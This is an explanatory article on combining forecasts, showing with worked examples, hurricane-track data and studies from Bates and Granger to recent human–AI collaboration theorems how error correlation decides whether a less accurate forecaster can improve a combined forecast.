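# Error correlation and why a less accurate predictor can still improve a combined forecast

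## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Forecast combination means computing one forecast from two or more, usually as a weighted average. Statisticians have studied it systematically since the 1960s, mostly with pairs of statistical models. The same arithmetic applies when one forecaster is a person and the other an algorithm, a pairing now common in weather offices, hospitals, courts and company planning departments. The algorithm is often more accurate. Whether the person's judgment can still improve the combined forecast depends largely on the extent to which the two make errors on the same cases and how much weight the person's judgment gets.

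Hurricane forecasting is one example. The US National Hurricane Center issues an official forecast of where a storm's center will be at eight lead times, from 12 hours to five days. Human forecasters write it after looking at the output of many computer models. After the season, the center measures the distance between each forecast position and the storm's actual position. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the average error for the Atlantic in 2025 as 20 nautical miles for the 12-hour forecasts and 162 for the five-day ones. The official forecasts were more accurate than every model in the comparison except Google DeepMind's AI model, which was slightly more accurate from 12 to 72 hours. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (Local 10, 2026) shows the DeepMind model still ahead the next year, with more accurate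 track forecasts than the official ones and every other publicly available model. Those figures cover the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to September 6.

Suppose a budget official proposes to publish the model's track as it stands and stop paying people to draw one. The value of keeping a human forecaster depends on whether the person and the model miss on the same storms and in the same direction. The average errors seem to support the proposal, but they cannot settle it because they show only how large each forecaster's misses are.

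### Errors that cancel and errors that pile up

An error is the outcome minus the forecast. If the forecast is 30 degrees and the temperature reaches 33, the error is +3. The sign matters here, because a +3 and a −3 cancel when someone averages the two forecasts. (Hurricane track error is a distance and has no sign, so an analyst who wanted to study cancellation would first have to split it into an east–west and a north–south part.)

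Bias is the average error. A forecaster whose temperatures are 2 degrees too low on average has a bias of +2, and adding 2 to every forecast removes it. The official Atlantic track forecasts of 2025 had this kind of bias, as they tended to place storms northeast of where they went. Error variance is the average squared error of a forecaster who has no bias. Errors of +20 and −20 give an error variance of 400, and smaller is better. Because errors are squared, one miss of 40 counts as much as four misses of 20.

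A weighted average gives each forecast a share, and the shares add up to one. If the model's forecast is 30 degrees, the person's is 34 and the person's share is a quarter, the combined forecast is 31. The errors combine in the same proportions, so it is easy to work out what a combination would have scored.

The following invented figures show east–west errors, in nautical miles, for a model and two people, Ana and Ben, on four storms. The last two columns show the errors of combined forecasts that give the model a weight of three quarters and the person one quarter.

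| Storm | Model | Ana | Ben | Model with Ana | Model with Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20 | +40 | +40 | +25 | +25 |
| 2 | −20 | 0 | 0 | −15 | −15 |
| 3 | +20 | −40 | 0 | +5 | +15 |
| 4 | −20 | 0 | −40 | −15 | −25 |
| Average squared error | 400 | 800 | 800 | 275 | 425 |

Ana and Ben were each exactly right twice, 40 too high once and 40 too low once, which gives each an error variance twice the model's. Giving Ana a quarter of the weight in a combination with the model cuts the model's average squared error by almost a third, while giving Ben the same weight raises it. No weight on Ben would bring the error below the model's own 400. A manager who judged the two on accuracy alone would drop both and miss the improvement from Ana.

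Ana and Ben differ in their error correlation with the model. Error correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how far two forecasters miss in the same direction on the same cases. For unbiased forecasters, it equals the average product of their errors on each case, divided by the product of the square roots of their error variances. Ana's products with the model are +800, 0, −800 and 0, which average to zero, so her error correlation with the model is 0. Ben's are +800, 0, 0 and +800, which average to 400. Dividing by 20 and by 28.3 gives a correlation of 0.71. A short formula gives the best weight from the two variances and the correlation.

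The same terms apply to yes/no events if we count the outcome as 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not. Someone who gave rain a 70% chance has an error of +0.3 if it rains and −0.7 if it stays dry. The Brier score is the average of the squared errors, which in this example are 0.09 for a rainy day and 0.49 for a dry one. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

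A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise at other levels. Two calibrated forecasters can differ in accuracy. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always gives 50% is calibrated and scores 0.25. A colleague who gives 90% on half the days and 10% on the other half, and is right about those rates, is also calibrated but more accurate, scoring 0.09. The Hurricane Center checks the calibration of its own probabilities. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the two-day outlooks for whether a storm will form were generally well calibrated in 2025, while the lower probabilities in the seven-day outlooks were somewhat too low.

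### Two research traditions

Psychologists were the first to compare people's predictions with those of formulas. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* set off decades of comparisons. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defined the two methods. Both start from data about a person or group, such as test results, interview ratings and life history. In the clinical method, someone considers the data informally, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a judgment. The mechanical method applies a fixed procedure, such as an equation, to the data.

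The formulas have mostly matched or beaten the experts. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the studies on human health and behavior and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the remaining studies, roughly half, the two were about equally accurate. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviewed a related line of work that fitted equations to experts' own past judgments. These equations nearly always predicted new cases better than the experts they were modeled on. The usual explanation is that an equation weighs the same facts the same way every time, while experts become less consistent when they are tired or distracted.

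An institution that must use only one method would do well to follow this record. But the record only compares the methods with each other, so it doesn't show whether combining them would work better than using the more accurate one alone.

In 1963 the statistician George Barnard compared a new method of forecasting airline traffic with an older one. The new method did better, but a simple average of the two forecasts beat both, as Granger (2001) recalled in *Combining Forecasts*. In 1969 John Bates and Clive Granger built on this result with a general method for combining forecasts, using weights that depend on each forecaster's past errors. In *The Combination of Forecasts* (reprinted in Granger, 2001), they argued that discarding the worse forecast is unwise if the aim is accuracy, because it "nearly always contains some useful independent information." It may draw on facts that the other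 forecast ignores, or it may make a different assumption about how the same facts are related. They cautioned that differing assumptions do not always make the combination better than the best single forecast.

In one of their examples, they forecast yearly output in the British gas, electricity and water sector from 1950 to 1965 with a straight-line trend and with an exponential one. Clements (2017) gives recalculated figures in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger’s Contributions to Forecasting*. The squared errors added up to 263.3 for the straight line and 84.4 for the exponential curve, yet a combination with a 16% weight on the straight line brought the total down to 78.8. However, the exponential forecasts had tended to run too high and the straight-line forecasts too low, so much of the cancellation was between two biases. When each year's forecast is corrected by the average of that method's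 past errors, the exponential curve alone reaches 77.0, and any positive weight on the straight line makes the result worse. The straight line had helped by offsetting a bias that this simple correction removes. The same can happen when a person's forecast is combined with a model's, so an analyst should remove bias from both before crediting the person with special knowledge.

In 1989 Clemen listed more than 200 works on combining forecasts and called their results virtually unanimous in showing that combining improves accuracy. Most of that evidence comes from forecasts that differ in useful ways. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues reviewed a further three decades of work in *Forecast combinations* (2022) and warned that combining is unlikely to help when all the forecasts rest on the same or heavily overlapping information.

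### Accuracy, extra information and its use

The budget official's proposal mixes three questions: which forecaster is more accurate, whether the less accurate one knows anything the other does not, and whether the procedure in use gets that knowledge into the final forecast. People often present a confident answer to one of these questions as an answer to all three.

Accuracy is the simplest to check, but both forecasters need scores on the same cases. The DeepMind model was not available early in the 2025 Atlantic season, so Cangialosi and colleagues left the first two storms out of the comparison. A single famous case proves little, even one like Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, when the DeepMind model pointed to the Florida Panhandle from the start while conventional models first pointed toward Louisiana (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). The ranking can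 also change with the quantity being forecast. In 2025 the DeepMind model was more accurate about where storms went, but the human forecasters were better than the models at predicting when a storm would suddenly strengthen.

A weaker forecast's incremental information is what it adds to our knowledge of the outcome once we know the stronger forecast. Comparing accuracy doesn't test for this. Economists instead call a forecast conditionally efficient with respect to a rival if the best combination of the two gives the rival no weight. In the invented example, the model passes this test against Ben but fails it against Ana, although it is more accurate than either. Clements notes that Granger and his colleague Paul Newbold urged this standard on economic modelers in the 1970s. They argued that beating a simple statistical forecast was too easy, and that the simple forecast should add nothing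 to a good model's forecast.

A less accurate forecaster can still improve a combined forecast. *The Future Role of Humans in the Weather Forecasting Process* compared official forecasts at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology with those of an automated system that Stern, the paper's author, had developed. Over 100 days in 2005, the official forecasts accounted for 42.3% of the variation in the weather and the automated ones for 43.2%. Stern calculated that a combination of the two would have accounted for 50.2%. Because calculations made after the fact tend to overstate how well a method works, he then tested the combined system on new days. Over a full year it accounted for 41.3% of the variation, against 33.4% for the official forecasts. The yearlong figures show that the automated system added something to the official forecasts. The evidence that the official forecasts added something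 to the automated ones comes from the earlier 100 days.

Forecasters may also not make full use of the information they have. Stern's forecasters had seen all the available computer guidance when they wrote their forecasts, so they had, in effect, already combined it in their heads. A plain average of their forecasts and the automated forecast was still better than their forecasts alone.

The hurricane comparison has the same complication. The Hurricane Center brought AI models into its real-time work in 2025, and the National Weather Service describes how forecasters began using them as guidance that season. Some of the models did not always arrive in time for routine use, but comparing the official track with a model's track is still closer to comparing a person who has the model with the model alone than to comparing independent human and machine forecasts. If the person with the model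 scores slightly worse, there are at least two explanations. The forecasters may have no information that the model lacks, or they may know something useful but depart from the model too far or on the wrong storms. The budget official's remedy suits only the first explanation. Under the second, the center should change how it combines the two, and might then reach complementarity, where person and model together do better than either alone.

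### What different kinds of evidence can show

A mathematical proof can show that a forecaster with a certain error variance and error correlation deserves a positive weight, but finding those values for radiologists or sales planners requires data.

Measuring directly how far a person's errors coincide with a model's requires scored records, in which both have judged the same cases and the outcomes are known. These records are contaminated if the person saw the model's answer first. A high correlation may then mean that the two reason from the same evidence, or only that the person copied the model.

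Experiments can separate these possibilities. A researcher randomly assigns people to judge a case before or after they see the model's output, so a difference between the groups comes from the order. Such experiments usually lose some realism, since the participants may be volunteers with little at stake and no experience of the particular model.

Data from systems in use are realistic but uncontrolled. In 2025, for example, Hurricane Center forecasters began using AI models, and the official Atlantic track errors were below their five-year average at every lead time, by as much as 14% at four days. To gauge how hard each season was, the center also runs a deliberately naive model that uses only past storm behavior and the storm's current motion. At the shorter lead times, that model's errors were also lower than usual, by up to 8%, so some of the improvement probably came from easier storms.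 At four and five days, its errors were slightly higher than usual, so easier storms don't explain the improvement at those lead times. It could have come from the AI models, better conventional models, or the forecasters.

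## When a weaker forecast earns a positive weight

Bates and Granger's formula for the best weight explains why Ana could improve the model's storm forecasts and Ben, who was just as accurate as Ana, could not. The derivation below follows the lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts*.

### The variance of a combined forecast

Suppose a model and a store manager both forecast a store's weekly unit sales, and neither is biased. The standard deviation of the errors, which indicates the size of a typical miss, is 10 units for the model and 15 for the manager. Their error variances are the squares of these numbers, 100 and 225.

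If the manager's weight is w, the model's weight is 1 − w, and the errors combine in the same shares:

combined error = (1 − w) × model's error + w × manager's error

Both errors average zero, so the combined error does too, whatever the weight. Squaring it and averaging over many weeks gives the combined error variance, V:

V = (1 − w)²m² + w²h² + 2w(1 − w)c

Here m is the standard deviation of the model's errors and h is that of the manager's. Their covariance, c, is the average product of the two errors. It equals the error correlation r times m times h, or 150r in this example.

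Because the weights are squared, a poor forecaster's own errors add little to V when its weight is small. With w at 0.1, the first term drops from 100 to 81, while the second adds only 2.25. Whether the combination improves on the model alone then depends on the third term. If the errors are uncorrelated, that term is zero and V is 83.25. If they are perfectly correlated, it adds 27 and V is 110.25, which is worse than the model alone.

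### The best weight and the correlation limit

Plotted against w, V is a U-shaped curve. Setting its slope to zero gives the weight at the bottom:

best w = (m² − c) / (m² + h² − 2c)

The denominator is the variance of the gap between the two forecasts, so it is positive unless the two never vary relative to each other. The sign of the best weight therefore depends on the numerator, which is positive when c is smaller than m². Replacing c with r × m × h and dividing both sides by m × h turns this into a rule about the correlation:

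r < m / h

The weaker forecaster earns a positive weight only if the error correlation is below the ratio of the better forecaster's error standard deviation to the weaker one's. For the manager, that limit is 10/15, or 0.667. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) gives the same condition for both weights to lie between zero and one.

For each unit of the model's error, the manager's error is on average r × h/m units in the same direction. At a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.75 units. So when the model is 10 units too low, the manager is on average 7.5 units too low, and moving the forecast a little toward the manager's figure brings it closer to the truth. At a correlation of 0.667, the manager is also 10 units too low on average, so the move doesn't improve the forecast.

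Ben's limit was 20/28.3, or 0.71, the same as his error correlation with the model, so his best weight was zero. Ana's errors had zero correlation with the model's, so her best weight was one third. That would have brought the average squared error down to 267, slightly below the 275 she achieved with a weight of one quarter.

The table shows the store example at several correlations. The model alone has an error variance of 100.

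| Error correlation | Manager's best weight | Variance at best weight | Variance with 10% on manager | Variance with 50% on manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 69.2 | 83.3 | 81.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 81.5 | 88.7 | 96.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 118.8 |
| 0.667 | 0 | 100 | 101.3 | 131.3 |
| 0.8 | −0.24 | 95.3 | 104.9 | 141.3 |

The improvement becomes small well before the correlation reaches the limit. At a correlation of 0.2, the best combination removes 18.5% of the model's error variance, which cuts the typical miss from 10 units to about 9. At 0.5, it removes only 3.6%, which leaves the typical miss at 9.8 units. The manager's forecast still adds information at that point, but a store might reasonably decide that the improvement is too small to justify paying a salary for it.

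With the best weight, the combination is never worse than the better forecaster, because the weaker one's weight can be set to zero. This is guaranteed only if the two variances and the correlation are known and stay the same in future weeks.

### Negative weights

At a correlation of 0.8, the manager's best weight is −0.24 and the model's is 1.24. The combined forecast then falls outside the range between the two forecasts, on the model's side. If the model predicts 100 units and the manager predicts 110, the combined forecast is about 98.

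This works because the manager tends to exaggerate the model's mistakes. At this correlation, when the model is 10 units too low, the manager is on average 12 too low. A manager's forecast below the model's therefore suggests that the model is too low, so the formula puts the combined forecast above the model's, away from the manager's. The manager's forecast still contains incremental information because it helps to predict the model's error.

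Few forecasters would trust such a negative weight, with good reason. It lowers the variance by 4.7 points if the correlation really is 0.8. If the true correlation is 0.5, it raises the variance to about 121, an increase more than four times as large as the reduction it could have achieved. The weight would also stop working if the manager found out about it and began to shade the forecasts.

### Too much weight on a useful judge

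The U-shaped curve is symmetrical around its lowest point. V equals the model's own variance when the manager's weight is zero, so it returns to that value at twice the best weight. Any positive weight below that point improves on the model alone, and any weight above it makes the forecast worse.

A plain average gives the manager half. It beats the model only if the manager's best weight is above a quarter, which in this example requires a correlation below 0.25. The general condition comes from setting w to one half in the formula for V and requiring the result to be below m²:

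r < (3m² − h²) / (2mh)

When the error correlation is between 0.25 and 0.667, the manager's forecast can improve the combination, but a plain average is less accurate than the stronger forecast alone. At a correlation of 0.5, the optimal weight on the manager's forecast is one seventh, and a weight of one half makes the error variance 19% higher than that of the stronger forecast alone. A company whose forecasts get worse under a 50:50 average therefore can't conclude that its managers have no useful information.

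The condition becomes harder to meet as the gap in accuracy widens. If the manager's error standard deviation is 1.2 times the model's, a plain average helps at any correlation below 0.65. At 1.73 times, it helps only if the correlation is negative. At three times or more, it can't help at all. When the two are equally accurate, equal weights are best at any correlation, but the benefit is small if the correlation is high.

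Giving the manager's forecast a small weight is much safer than taking a plain average. With a 10% weight, the combined forecast is better than the model alone at any error correlation below 0.62. Even at a correlation of 0.8, the 10% weight raises the error variance by only 5%, compared with 41% for the plain average.

### Adding more people

A store with several managers could average their forecasts before combining the result with the model's. Suppose that each has the same error variance, h², and the same covariance with the model, and that any two managers' errors have a correlation of s. The average of k managers then has an error variance of

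h² × (s + (1 − s)/k)

As k grows, the second part shrinks toward zero while the first stays the same. If s is 0.6, four managers together are as accurate as 1.4 managers with uncorrelated errors, and an unlimited number are as accurate as 1.7.

When each manager's errors have a correlation of 0.2 with the model's, adding one manager at the best weight reduces the combined forecast's error variance to 81.5. If the managers' errors have a correlation of 0.6 with one another, four managers reduce it to 75.2, and adding more could never bring it below 72. If the correlation among them is only 0.2, four managers reduce it to 62.3. In that case, their average is more accurate than the model and gets 54% of the weight.

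Averaging the forecasts of similar managers does not change the covariance of their errors with the model's, so the numerator of the best weight, m² − c, is the same for a hundred managers as for one. If one manager's best weight is zero, the best weight for the average of any number of similar managers is also zero, however much they disagree with each other.

In practice, forecasters' errors tend to be strongly correlated. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, compared the real GDP forecasts of pairs of participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists. Of 1,229 pairs, only one had a negative error correlation, and few had one below 0.4. Some of this correlation comes from shocks that no economist could have predicted. Elliott also proved that if all forecasters' errors share a common part, and the remaining parts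 have no other common factor, the error variance of the combined forecast approaches the variance of the shared part as more forecasters are added. This limit is the same for plain averages and optimal weights.

### Bates and Granger's airline forecasts

The first example in Bates and Granger's paper uses airline forecasts that Barnard compared in 1963. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, reprint the monthly errors for passenger miles flown in 1953. One set of forecasts came from exponential smoothing, which updates a running average as new figures arrive, and the other from a method by the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins. Their average squared errors were 196 and 188. The plain average of the two forecasts had an average squared error of 150, which is 20% lower than that of the more accurate method.

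Averaging helped most when the two methods erred in opposite directions. In July one was 24 too high and the other 10 too low, so the average missed by only 7. In March both were too low, by 18 and 24, and the average was still 21 too low. Over the year the two error series have a correlation of about 0.56. That is high, but the methods were almost equally accurate, so the weaker one would earn a positive weight at any correlation below 0.98.

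The airline forecasts are a better example of combination than the gas, electricity and water forecasts, where most of the gain came from two opposite biases offsetting each other. Both airline methods forecast too high on average. If we subtract each method's average error over the year from its monthly errors, the smoothing method becomes the better of the two at 173, and the plain average scores 138, which is still a 20% improvement.

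Applying the formula to the twelve months in hindsight gives the smoothing method 47.5% of the weight and lowers the average squared error only from 150.0, the result with equal weights, to 149.9. An analyst who had estimated the weights from a few earlier months could have improved very little on equal weights and could have done much worse.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Combinations that use estimated optimal weights are often less accurate than plain averages of the same forecasts. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, but Clemen traces the observation to a 1974 comparison by Newbold and Granger, in which weights that depended on estimated correlations did poorly. In a competition that Spyros Makridakis ran on 1,001 economic series in the early 1980s, the plain average did better than the other combination tested. Wang and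 colleagues report that an equal-weight combination still came third on the yearly series in the later M4 competition.

Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, tried five ways of estimating weights and found two that beat the plain average. Clemen still reads their work as confirming that it is usually better to ignore correlations when setting weights.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to error in the weights, which forecasters must estimate from a limited number of past cases. In the store example, suppose 20 weeks of records give an error correlation of 0.5, with a conventional 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.77 for the true correlation. Even if the manager knows the two standard deviations exactly, the best weight for the weaker forecast could be anything from −0.17 to 0.29. With 100 weeks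 of records and the same estimate, the range is still 0.04 to 0.22.

Claeskens and colleagues worked out how this uncertainty affects the combined forecast. The textbook derivation treats the weight as fixed, but an estimated weight varies from sample to sample. If it varies independently of the forecasts, V increases by the weight's variance times the variance of the gap between the forecasts. At a correlation of 0.5, the gap between the manager's and the model's forecasts has a variance of 175. An estimated weight with a standard deviation of 0.15 around the best value therefore adds 3.9 to the combined variance, while the best weight reduces it by only 3.6. If the analyst estimates the weight from the same data as the forecasts, the weight and the forecasts are usually related, and the combination can be biased even if neither forecast is.

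In their simulations, they generated artificial series, estimated the weights for two forecasts from 30 observations, and repeated this a million times for each setting. When the two forecasts were about equally accurate, the estimated optimal weights gave an error variance 3% to 4% higher than equal weights did. When one forecast was much more accurate, the estimated weights did better than equal weights by up to about 15%. A simpler formula that used the two variances and ignored the correlation achieved nearly all of that improvement.

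In *Combining Forecasts - On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights*, Elliott and Liao (2025) argue that optimal weights could usually improve only slightly on a plain average of professional economists' forecasts, because the economists' accuracy is similar and their errors are positively correlated. They formed 6,648 groups of three from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, each with more than 40 quarters in common. In about half the groups, the plain average beat the estimated weights on quarters not used to estimate them. They also examined the cases where averaging everyone loses most to the optimal weights, assuming equal accuracy, no negative correlations and no negative weights. In those cases, it was best to drop some forecasters and average the rest.

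By their rough measure, under favorable conditions, each estimated weight raises the error variance by a fraction of about 1/n, where n is the number of past cases. Two forecasts need only one estimated weight, since the other follows from it. At an error correlation of 0.2, the store needs about five weeks of records before estimated weights beat the model alone. At 0.5 it needs about 27 weeks, and after that the advantage can't exceed 3.6%.

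Noise in the final scores also makes the results harder to interpret. Chan and Pauwels (2015), in *Is it optimal to combine forecast with a simple average?*, simulated data from a known process and compared a plain average of two simplified forecasts with a forecast from the true process. On a test of five cases, the plain average appeared to win more than 40% of the time, but fewer than 4% of the comparisons were statistically significant. Some of the reported wins and losses of plain averages are probably due to such luck.

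The latest work suggests that estimated weights can do better if the analyst also accounts for how errors persist over time. Liu and Vasnev noticed that the airline combination tended to miss in the same direction from one month to the next. Adding half of the previous month's error to each new forecast would have cut the average squared error from 150 to 103, a larger improvement than combining had produced. They chose one half for simplicity, but after seeing the 1953 results, so that figure overstates the improvement. Still, in their tests on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a correction of about that size often helped, and it made estimated optimal weights competitive where they had done poorly.

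Much of this research concerns forecasters of similar accuracy, and its advice doesn't transfer directly to a person paired with a better model. Equal weights are close to the best weights when forecasters are similar, which is why Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, could recommend starting from the assumption that the forecasters are interchangeable, as Elliott recounts. For the store, a plain average is a bad starting point unless the correlation is low, so estimated weights usually have to beat the model alone.

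Ignoring the correlation is even riskier advice. Smith and Wallis support it, and it does no harm when two forecasters are equally accurate, because the best weight is then one half whatever the correlation. In the store, it means assuming that the manager's errors are unrelated to the model's, which is the point in question. The manager then gets 31% of the weight regardless of the actual correlation. That weight is nearly ideal at a correlation of 0.2, but above about 0.48 it makes the combination worse than the model alone. A store with a short record would do better to start the manager at a small weight, perhaps 10%, and raise it only as evidence accumulates.

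### Why stated confidence cannot replace a record

An organization with no record of past cases might hope to do without one by asking both forecasters how sure they are. If the model gives an event a 90% chance and the person gives it 40%, the model seems more confident, and it may look sensible to follow it. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that no rule of this kind is safe. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

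- The event is a yes/no event, and the score is the share of cases that the final answer gets right.
- There are two or more forecasters, and each gives a calibrated probability. Alone, each would answer yes above 50% and no below it.
- The combining rule sees only those probabilities. It always gives the same answer to the same set of probabilities, and it has no data on how the forecasters' answers and the outcomes go together.
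- The guarantee must hold in every possible setting in which the forecasters are calibrated, including settings where their errors are related in awkward ways.

Under these assumptions, the only rules guaranteed to do at least as well as the *least* accurate forecaster are those that always follow the same forecaster, with two exceptions. The rule may depart from that forecaster when another gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. When the chosen forecaster gives exactly 50%, the rule may pick either answer, but it must pick the same one every time.

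The theorem shows that any rule that really uses both forecasters will do worse than both of them in some setting, and that calibration alone does not rule that setting out. A rule that always follows either the person or the model falls short wherever the other is better, so no rule can guarantee matching the better forecaster. The theorem does not show that combining fails in most settings, or even in typical ones.

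Peng and colleagues prove this by building such a setting for any rule that sometimes overrules each forecaster. The following invented example applies their construction to a rule that averages the two probabilities and answers yes if the average is above 50%.

| Cases | Person's probability | Model's probability | Did the event happen? | Answer from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 40% | No | Yes |
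| 27 | 90% | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | No | Yes |
| 27 | 100% | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | Yes | Yes |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. The person gave a 90% chance 30 times, and the event happened 27 times. The person gave a 40% chance five times, and the event happened twice. Every event given 100% happened. The same is true of the model.

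Each forecaster alone gets 5 of the 64 cases wrong. The person wrongly answers yes in the first row and no in the last, while the model wrongly answers yes in the third row and no in the fourth. The average gets 6 wrong, so it is less accurate than either forecaster. A rule that follows whichever forecaster is more confident makes the same 6 mistakes.

The first and fourth rows show the problem. When the person forecasts 90%, the event happens 90% of the time overall, but it never happens in the cases where the model forecasts 40%. Calibration describes each forecaster separately, while combining their forecasts requires knowing how often the event happens for each pair of forecasts.

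A record of both forecasters on the same cases would supply that knowledge. In this example, it would show that the answer should be no whenever one forecaster says 90% and the other says 40%, and a rule that used this would get all 64 cases right. Real records never show such a clear pattern, and estimates from a small record face the same difficulties as in the combination puzzle. Peng and colleagues identify one other source of guarantees, independence between the forecasters' predictions. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet used independence to prove that a majority of jurors is more accurate than one juror, provided each is right more often than not. But nobody can simply assume that a person's predictions are independent of a model's.

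The exception for certainty also helps in the example. If the person decides every case except those where the model's forecast is 100%, the number of mistakes falls from 5 to 3. This suggests letting one party decide and having the other step in only to correct obvious errors. Stepping in requires real certainty, and a calibrated 95% is not enough because it may be far off in just those cases where the other forecaster disagrees.

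The theorem also depends on counting answers as right or wrong. Under the Brier score, a plain average of two probabilities never scores worse than the worse of the two forecasters. In the example, the average scores 0.047 and each forecaster alone scores 0.061, so averaging gives more wrong answers but better probabilities. This guarantee is also weak, because the average can still do worse than the better forecaster. At a correlation of 0.5, the store's 50:50 average had an error variance of 118.8, lower than the manager's 225 but higher than the model's 100.

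Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, respond to the theorem by removing its restriction on the information a combining rule can use. They summarize Peng and colleagues as showing that complementarity is generally impossible for rules that use only the forecasters' overall accuracy. This overstates the result, which shows only that complementarity can't be guaranteed, and understates its scope, which includes rules that use a separate probability for every case. The alternative Campagner and colleagues propose is still reasonable. They let the rule depend on details of the case, such as something a doctor notices about a particular patient, and show that complementarity then depends on whether either party can identify and correct the other's errors.

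In a yes/no task, overruling a model improves accuracy if it corrects more errors than it introduces. If a doctor overrules the model on 50 patients and is right about 30 of them, the final decisions include 10 more correct diagnoses than the model's. If the doctor is right about only 20, the hospital would have done better to keep the model's answers. The hospital can't tell which happened without checking the outcomes of the cases where the doctor and the model disagreed.

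## Independent errors are not the same as independent information

Two forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even if the forecasters rely on different facts. Every forecast error includes the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted, and that part is the same for every forecaster. If a fire closes a store for two days, the manager's sales forecast and the model's are both too high, even if they used no data in common.

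### The shared part of every error

Suppose an outcome is the sum of three independent quantities, each of which averages zero:

outcome = a + b + u

Their variances are 4, 1 and 5. The model has data only on a, the person knows only b, and nobody can observe u. The best forecast from the model's data is a, and the person's best forecast is b.

The model's error is then b + u, with a variance of 6, and the person's is a + u, with a variance of 9. The two errors share only u, so their covariance is 5. Dividing by the square root of 6 × 9 gives an error correlation of 0.68, although the two forecasters share no information.

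Under the rule from the previous section, the person's forecast still gets a positive weight because the error correlation is below the limit, the square root of 6/9, or 0.82. The best weight is (6 − 5) / (6 + 9 − 10), or 0.2, which lowers the error variance from 6 to 5.8. Adding the two forecasts instead gives a + b, which leaves u as the only error and lowers the variance to 5, so the best average achieves a fifth of the available improvement.

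The rest is lost because the weights must sum to one, so the person's forecast can gain weight only if the model's loses it. The best average is 0.8a + 0.2b. It gives up a fifth of a, which the model had right, to include a fifth of b. Its error is 0.2a + 0.8b + u, with a variance of 0.16 + 0.64 + 5.

Averaging suits two noisy readings of the same thing, such as two thermometers in one room. It is less suitable when the forecasts describe different parts of the outcome. Suppose a store usually sells 100 units a week. The model forecasts 103 because of a holiday, and the manager, who doesn't know the holiday's effect, forecasts 101 because a competitor has closed. The competitor's closure is a reason to add one unit to the model's forecast, so the best forecast is 104. Any average of 103 and 101 would wrongly lower the model's forecast instead.

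A plain average does even worse, with an error variance of 6.25, compared with 6 for the model alone. Hendry and Clements (2002), in *Pooling of Forecasts*, studied pairs of models that each leave out what the other includes. When the two sets of facts are unrelated, a plain average beats the better model only if the part the worse model misses has less than three times the variance of the part the better one misses, and here it has four times the variance.

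The size of u changes the error correlation a great deal and the best weights not at all:

| Variance of u | Error correlation | Person's best weight | Model alone | Best average | Sum of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.2 | 6 | 5.8 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.2 | 21 | 20.8 | 20 |
| 95 | 0.97 | 0.2 | 96 | 95.8 | 95 |

Elliott (2011), in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, proved this for any number of forecasters. As the unpredictable part, which all the forecasters share, grows, all the error correlations approach 1. The optimal weights don't change, but the proportional benefit of using them shrinks. In one simulation the best weights for three forecasters were about 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. Equal weights raised the error variance by 26% when the standard deviation of the shared part was 1, but by only 2% when it was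 3. At 4, equal weights were slightly better, because the optimal weights had to be estimated. Elliott offers this as a further explanation of the forecast combination puzzle. The shared part can also make forecasters look like a herd, all on one side of the outcome, when their forecasts are spread evenly around the best possible forecast.

For yes/no events, the shared part of the errors is usually large, because the outcome is 0 or 1 and an honest forecast is often somewhere in between. Suppose two people forecast a fair coin toss by each independently picking 40% or 60% at random. Neither has any information about the outcome, yet their errors have a correlation of 0.96. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, took an average error correlation of 0.77 between three language models as a sign that they amount to one source plus noise, but that figure includes the error all three share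 because the outcome was uncertain.

### Why averaged probabilities are too timid

Averaging wastes information in the same way when the forecasts are probabilities. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) gives an example with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, flips it and gets heads. A forecaster who sees this should give a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed. If a second forecaster saw the same flip, both say 2/3, and the right combined answer is 2/3. If the second forecaster instead saw another flip of the same coin that also landed heads, both still say 2/3, but the right combined answer is 4/5.

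The two forecasts are identical in both situations, so a formula that uses only the forecasts cannot determine which answer is right. An average gives 2/3 either way. If separate flips land one heads and one tails, the forecasts are 2/3 and 0. Their average of 1/3 is also wrong, because the tails proves that the coin is fair.

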